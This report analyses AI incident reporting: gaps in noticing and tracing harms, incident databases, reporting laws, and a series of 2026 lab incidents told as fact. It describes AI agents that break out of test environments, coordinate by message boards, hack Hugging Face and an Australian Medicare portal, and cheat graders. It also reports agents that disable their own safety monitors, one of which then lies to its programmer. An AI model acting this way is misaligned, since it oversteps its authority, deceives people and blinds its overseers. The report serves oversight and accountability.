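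A developer learns of a harm only if someone notices it, traces it to the right model and reports it, so the losses at each step multiply. Suppose people notice half of all harms, trace 40 percent of those to the right model, and report a quarter of the ones they trace. Then 5 percent of harms (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25) reach the developer, and if the developer acts on half of these, 2.5 percent of all harms lead to a fix. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Nearly all airliner crashes get back to the manufacturer, because a crash is obvious, the type of aircraft is known and governments investigate.

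A 5 percent reporting rate may be enough for common faults, because a developer doesn't need to hear from every victim. If a fault harms 100 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of getting a report through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. If it harms five people, the chance is about 23 percent. But this calculation doesn't apply to harms that no victim can notice. The developer may never hear about those, however many people suffer them, so the average reporting rate matters less than which kinds of harm go unnoticed.

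### Harms by visibility

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by volunteers and researchers, includes some harms that are easy to see and others that are hard to see. The four examples below come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a list of new entries by the database's editor.

Some harms are sudden, and it is clear without an investigation whose system was involved. In April 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a waterway.

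Other harms develop gradually. OpenAI's model GPT-4o allegedly reinforced the delusions of a Californian, Michael Lines, before he attempted suicide in March 2025. A person in that state may believe that only the chatbot understands him, and each message may look harmless on its own. The database added the case more than a year later.

Harm can also be spread thinly over many people. Fuel-pricing software from Kalibrate allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices, in a case the database dates to June 2022. A driver who overpaid by a few cents a gallon would have had little reason to suspect an algorithm and even less to sue.

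The least visible harms occur within an organisation's decisions. Eightfold AI's hiring tools allegedly scored job applicants for employers without telling the applicants. An applicant who is turned down sees only the rejection. The employer could examine the scores but has no reason to complain if it likes the people it hired.

Only the Lines case clearly involves a frontier developer's model, and three of the four cases are allegations. All four became public, so they understate how well such harms can stay hidden. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. In their example, no victim can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

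### What blocks attribution

Even when people notice a harm, they may be unable to connect it to a model. Usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and the user may be a child, may be deluded or may have died. Relatives can read the conversation only if they can get into the account and the user has not deleted the conversation.

Another problem is that harm can be hard to trace to a developer when its model runs inside another company's product. In one entry in Atherton's list, CoCounsel, a legal research assistant from Westlaw, reportedly generated false quotations for a court case. The entry's title names the product but not the underlying model. A judge can sanction the lawyer without finding out which model wrote the quotations, and the product's supplier may switch models without telling its customers.

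Missing logs can make a known failure impossible to explain. Crash investigators have flight recorders, whereas a deployer may not have kept the prompt, the model version or a record of what an agent did. Because models can answer the same question differently each time, a developer that receives only a screenshot may be unable to reproduce the fault.

A developer that releases a model's weights usually receives no usage data. A criminal who runs the model privately will not report what it did. If victims trace the harm to the model, the developer may reasonably reply that someone altered it.

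### What the incident databases catch

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, and its editors do not decide whether the allegations are true. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. Excluding such events keeps the archive manageable but leaves out most evidence on which safeguards work.

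By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1,618. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which listed about 18,935 entries in mid-November. It is larger partly because software collects its entries from the news and labels them, and partly because it includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent ones include a forecast of job losses in Germany and Norway's limits on new data centres. The monitor also groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can create a second entry.

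A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three sources in September 2026, after removing duplicates and OECD entries without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of these, and the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied the other 2,872.

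All three collections depend heavily on the press, so developers seldom first learn of a failure from them. By the time an incident enters a database, a journalist has usually written about it and has probably asked the developer for comment. Researchers can still use the collections to find patterns across companies.

The counts also depend on who looks for incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven contributors had submitted more than 70 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. In 2026, Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election and searched the local press for earlier cases. His search produced a cluster of entries from Kosovo, which he warns readers not to treat as a measure of how often such harms happen there.

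Trends in incidents are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, and neither shows whether a given use of AI has become more dangerous.

Developers' threat reports reveal some cases that journalists would miss. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described how it had detected a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The company could see the accounts involved, which the victims could not. But these reports concern deliberate abuse by users, and the developer chooses which cases to publish. They would not normally include cases where the model misled a customer by mistake.

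### How much goes unreported

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the gap for conversations in which American users sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots, and arrived at about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For 2025, a search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matching entries. The OECD's monitor had 77, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general news stories.

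Most of the databases' entries on individuals concern deaths, injuries or suicidal crises, whereas the estimate counts bad replies, many of which may have led to nothing worse. The ratio of three in a million therefore does not show what share of harms the databases catch. The estimate may also be too high, because Mengesha and colleagues took failure rates from OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about suicide and applied them to all conversations on the subject and to other companies' chatbots. Still, the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for press reports to give a fair idea of how often chatbots respond badly.

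Their other finding is more favourable to developers. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from about 60 percent to a third between the two years. The number of conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while bad replies rose by a factor of about 1.7. Anyone who counted only incidents would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per use. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in this improvement, and their model gives it a 59 percent probability.

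Companies have little reason to report AI incidents voluntarily. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which concerns India, attributes under-reporting to organisations' hesitancy, a lack of incentives and the voluntary nature of existing schemes. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether a legal duty to inform investors makes up for this under-reporting. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers compared 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after them.

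For half of the incidents, the company involved never disclosed that type of risk. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent. Their filings covered the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk in the chatbot case but not in the Turkish one.

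This evidence covers only what companies admit in public, and a company can learn of a fault and repair it without telling investors. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Disclosure is improving, since the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

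### Whether reports lead to fixes

No study has established how often a report about an AI system leads to a repair. Allmendinger and colleagues describe three cases where a company acted. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, My AI. They attribute these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to disclosure to investors.

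A company that quietly fixes a fault leaves little for researchers to find, so the three cases do not show that developers act only under pressure. In one exception, OpenAI withdrew its long-running model before any outsider complained, and chose to disclose it. The cases do suggest that publicity helps, as does other research. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit of several companies' AI systems, after which the companies narrowed the error gaps it had published.

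### Duties to report serious incidents

Publicity cannot help with incidents that nobody outside the company knows about, so several governments now require developers to report the most serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) connects such reporting to Perrow's theory of normal accidents. If some severe incidents are inevitable, developers need to learn from them as well as try to prevent them.

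| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities | Not required |
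| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summaries from January 2027 |
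| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Individual reports not required |

California's triggers are narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they include death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or from theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

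None of the four harms in Atherton's list would meet this standard. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably qualify only under the provision on deception, and lawyers could dispute even that. European law covers more kinds of harm, but Mengesha and colleagues object that its definition still excludes many that most people would consider serious. A duty to report only disasters also misses the smaller failures that precede them, which aviation collects through confidential reports from pilots.

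California can still learn of harm in two ways if the developer does not report it. Members of the public can submit reports themselves, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who reveal that their company has broken the reporting rules. Neither helps much if the person affected does not know that a frontier model was involved.

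No authority appears to have published an incident report under any of these laws. California's emergency office must begin issuing its summaries by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. European authorities can investigate the reports they receive, but they do not have to combine or publish them. A confidential report may still lead the developer involved to fix a fault, but its rivals may have the same fault in their models and not hear about it.

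Other governments may go further. According to the OECD's monitor, Australia announced in November 2026 a regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, after learning that an OpenAI agent had breached a health department website in June.

### What developers can see for themselves

Developers can object that this chain matters less to them than to an aircraft maker. They have records of conversations with hundreds of millions of people, which they can search for faults nobody has reported. Airlines also analyse data from routine flights, but they have no record of what each passenger wanted or whether the journey helped.

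OpenAI's work on suicide is good evidence for this objection. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also measured how its models responded. From these results, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave acceptable replies about 40 percent of the time until July 2025, and about 92 percent from October. OpenAI could find the fault in its own data without relying on users to report it, then change the model and measure the result.

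But a developer has to decide to look for a particular fault. Bereaved families had already sued chatbot companies by the time OpenAI published these figures, so the older kind of feedback may have helped direct OpenAI's attention to the problem. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, and outsiders could not tell whether Google had measured the problem.

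Usage data also doesn't show what happened after a model responded. A developer can see that its model recommended a dose of medicine, but not whether the user took it. Many business customers restrict how long a developer may keep their data or whether its staff may read it, and a developer gets no usage data when others run its open-weight model themselves. Most importantly, the person harmed may never have used the model. If an employer asks a model to rank 500 applicants, the developer's logs contain only an ordinary request and a ranked list. An applicant wrongly placed last has no reason to complain to the developer, because they don't know the list exists.

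## How laboratories reported and answered their own incidents in 2026

A developer has records of what its agents do in its own tests, though it may never hear about a job applicant whom its model ranked last. When those agents break into another organisation, the developer is often the only party that can fully explain what happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed such incidents in 2026. Their accounts give some evidence of how quickly developers notice their mistakes, whom they tell and what they change, which can be compared with the standard set by aviation.

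### What aviation does with small mistakes

In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew relied on a confusing map and misinterpreted reports from air traffic control. Investigators learned that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA lacked. As Perrow recounts in *Normal Accidents*, the US regulator, the FAA, had sponsored an officially non-punitive reporting scheme in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers did not support it. They had reason to be wary, since the FAA could also punish them.

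After the crash, the FAA sponsored another scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and let NASA supervise it. NASA has no power over pilots' licences, and it hired a contractor to run the scheme. People who reported their mistakes received immunity except in extreme cases. The scheme succeeded. It was receiving over 4,000 reports a year when Perrow wrote about it, and LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) puts the number at thousands a month. Anyone can search the reports. In one, a crew described how a late change of runway had forced them to descend too steeply and miss their assigned altitude. The FAA changed the approach procedure without waiting for a crash.

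Serious accidents also need an outside investigator willing to examine the owner's conduct. In the four ship collisions that Leo Tasca studied, the official findings left out the shipowner's fault, which came out only through lawsuits. By this standard, a good account of an AI incident covers what the company did as well as what the model did.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents managed to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. The agents entered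 Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level control in several parts of the network less than 13 hours after running their first commands there.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

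The leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). United's 1974 warning failed to reach another airline, but at OpenAI a warning failed to reach other people in the same company. Barkett and colleagues call this structural secrecy. The OpenAI case is better evidence for their argument than the resignations they cite, because OpenAI itself describes what some employees knew and others did not.

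The decision on 27 June is harder to classify, because the responders had seen the message board. They may have grown used to odd behaviour. They may also have struggled to tell a fault from a success, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI does not explain the advice or say whether a deadline influenced it, so there is not enough evidence to attribute the decision to production pressure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

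OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. Its staff found stolen login details and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

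OpenAI then moved quickly, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. But the headline of its announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described the two companies as partnering to address a security incident and omitted that one of them had caused it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outsiders' joint report to 91. Both came out on 26 August, just over six weeks after the attack.

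The three outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there, because the company twice invited them back. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents had come for the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues' access led them to conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI later confirmed that its scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their results.

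The investigators could not examine OpenAI's conduct in the same way. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded the quality of its safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording and emphasis.

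They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They expect some errors remain. An aviation investigator would not normally use the manufacturer's equipment to interpret the wreckage, though Sol's involvement does not mean it slanted the analysis.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The criticism is fair as it applies to the company's conduct. METR itself has called for broader inquiries, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take months.

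OpenAI's own report compares well with the official findings in Tasca's four cases, because it describes the company's missed warnings. But OpenAI left it to a separate internal review to explain why its staff responded as they did. Readers know that on-call staff thought the test could continue in June, but not what they knew or who could have overruled them.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

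OpenAI was much slower to report a smaller breach. On 18 June, an internal agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to obtain unpublished data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached personal records.

OpenAI discovered this only when it searched its past tests and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the agency's staff did not open the matter for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's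 AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI had already accounted for 84 days of it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. Neither explanation accounts well for why the company waited a month and then emailed a general inbox. OpenAI has since promised to notify victims before it fully understands a breach, and it says it did so when an agent hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing.

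| Breach | OpenAI identified it | It told the affected organisation | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| New South Wales government, the week before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

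The improvement is large, although the evidence for it is one later case and OpenAI's own account. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Sending it counts in the company's favour, since OpenAI could probably have stayed silent. Kwon's answer also means that governments learn of such breaches only if the developer looks for them and chooses to report them.

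The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time of the Australian hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review.

### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public learned of the earliest case about three months after it happened. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts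 since the Hugging Face attack and found no breach of an Australian government website, but no outsider has confirmed this.

Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own in August and September. The sequence suggests that one company's disclosure prompted others to check their records or speak up, as shared reports do in aviation. But aviation reports can warn others before anyone is hurt, whereas AI developers began sharing information only after an attack on an outside company had made the news.

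The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did better with the incident in its own test. It caught the incident after three days and published its findings in August. It may have found candour easier than a company would because it had no model to sell or launch to protect. Three days is still a long time when agents can take over much of a company's network in half a day.

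Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. This supports OpenAI's claim that the underlying problem is common to the industry, but it does not explain why OpenAI took almost eight weeks to respond effectively after first seeing a message board.

### Whether the repairs worked

OpenAI paused some training after the attack. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff paged about a severe alert are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised to decide in advance who may stop an experiment. Carlucci and colleagues had looked for such a person in developers' public documents and found none.

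OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This evidence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitor's detection of that kind of behaviour. A new incident soon provided a fairer test.

On 20 September, another agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that no court has tested his account. If his account is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at detecting breaches but still took longer to stop one than its own plan allowed.

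In October, two OpenAI agents interfered with the monitoring itself. One had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat service, and it treated this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI published both cases within weeks and admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Disclosing a failure promptly, before understanding it, is close to what aviation asks of pilots. But the failures also show that a reporting system based on automatic monitoring can stop receiving reports when agents disable the monitors.

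OpenAI was meanwhile working through a backlog of incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune, counted 19 on the company's public list in mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to find or publish them. In one, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed. In another, an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it.

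In the hospital case, another AI model was grading the agent's work, and it accepted some of the answers without consistently flagging how the agent had got them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in September that when a grader misses successful cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found a similar pattern in a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Attempts to probe the test environment became more common during the run, and the training reinforced them.

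OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack, but it is the clearest case so far of an AI company's own process producing the errors it was supposed to remove. The errors came from a faulty scoring method, which a developer can correct, and not necessarily from commercial pressure.

### Whether staff can speak

At least one team at OpenAI knew in May that an agent was communicating and going online without permission. OpenAI has not said whether anyone on that team tried to escalate the matter. According to the published accounts of the main incidents, the problems were discovered through alerts, retrospective searches and victims rather than whistleblowers.

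California's SB 53 might not have helped an employee who was worried in May. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. But they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An agent leaving notes for other agents would hardly have looked like a catastrophic risk at the time.

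SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. Of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. It is unclear from their incidents how often employees use these policies or what happens after they do.

Staff can resign in protest, as Jan Leike did in 2024, but a resignation usually conveys a general complaint and removes a critic from the company. Staff can also act together, as in July 2026, when over 1,100 people signed an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter suggests that many people in the industry felt able to take a public position, but it is poor evidence that they could report a particular fault, because signatories are protected by their numbers and do not have to accuse a manager or reveal a secret.

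Permission to speak may not be enough. From the late 1970s, airlines trained junior officers to challenge captains and taught captains to listen. LSE Business Review describes scripts for getting a colleague's attention, stating a concern, proposing a solution and getting explicit agreement. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders already knew about the message board, but the on-call staff still advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A rule that makes staff justify continuing, such as the one OpenAI adopted in August, addresses that failure more directly than a whistleblowing policy does.

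### Openness or compulsion

OpenAI's defenders can point to much that it disclosed voluntarily. It released its agents' private reasoning, gave outsiders over a thousand transcripts, and told Australia about a breach that might otherwise have stayed secret. It had also described how its long-running model escaped a sandbox before the attack became public. OpenAI told the Sydney hearing that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

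The argument that OpenAI was compelled to disclose its incidents rests mainly on the order of events. OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. By then, Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system, so OpenAI could not have expected to stay anonymous for long. The attack also led to the search that uncovered the Medicare breach. In early July, when OpenAI believed the damage was confined to its own systems, it told the software's maker about the flaw but made no public announcement.

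Both readings fit parts of the record. Outsiders forced the most important disclosure, while OpenAI volunteered many of the later ones after deciding to search its records. Its conduct before 16 July is the better guide to its ordinary incentives, because it was not yet under outside scrutiny. On that evidence, OpenAI shared some near misses it had understood and dealt with, but had no dependable way to recognise the ones that led to the Hugging Face incident.

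California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses it of stonewalling state investigations. According to his complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80.

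Part of the gap may be a backlog rather than concealment, because the public list was still growing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* also notes that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, as TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports, but he has sued only OpenAI.

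The suit could discourage searches like OpenAI's. A company that looks hard for its mistakes will find more of them, and the state is now citing OpenAI's own count against it. Aviation reduces this problem by giving immunity to pilots who report their mistakes. That immunity does not cover an airline whose aircraft kills people, and an intrusion into another company's systems is closer to an accident than to flying at the wrong altitude. A trial could also establish who advised on 27 June that the test could continue, and why. OpenAI excluded that question from the outside inquiry and left it out of its own report.

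## Whether competition and ownership override caution

OpenAI has not said whether a deadline influenced the staff who let its hacking test continue in June 2026. Larger decisions that year are easier to judge because the developers announced them and gave reasons. The most relevant are those in which a developer had to either drop a precaution or accept losing money or ground to competitors. A pause that involves no such loss is poor evidence either way, as is an untested promise.

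### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

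Anthropic withdrew a safeguard and, according to Firstpost, told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is some of the evidence needed to show that the industry is error-inducing.

Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up "less safe" (policy quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*). That may be right, but every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. Anthropic now pauses only if its leaders decide that two conditions hold at once. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that blaming competitive pressure for the change oversimplifies it but isn't wrong, and reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

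Anthropic's conduct that spring seems to have been more cautious than its new policy. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, the delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its promise to wait. A company can be careful without such a promise, but outsiders then have no way to know in advance when it will stop, or to object if it doesn't.

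### The release of Astra

In August, OpenAI's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a goal.

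On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. It started the rollout two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI had made real changes in that time. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack with its safeguards off. Sol tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, although OpenAI designed the tests and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

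OpenAI also restricted what it sold. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report, reports that Astra refuses advanced requests such as writing a working attack on a software flaw. At first, only a small group of testers could use its full cyber abilities. The company gave up some business from security customers, at least for a while, but could soon sell the model for everything else.

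### What the pauses covered

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work several times in 2026. Some interruptions involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Anthropic's latest delay involves pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

| Decision | Trigger | What it covered | Duration | What ended it |
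|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Signs of Critical cyber capability | Release, and internal work below the new security standard | Until early September | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI pauses training after the Hugging Face attack | The attack, then evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | New security and monitoring requirements |
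| OpenAI pauses again, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after a search for weaknesses |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | More deception and overstepping in tests | A public release planned for October | Cancelled | OpenAI plans to train new models from the same base |
| Anthropic delays its next model | A decision to raise its standards; no incident | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Due to start in January 2027 |

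Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI's first pause was only partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune reported at the time. But OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stronger security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models.

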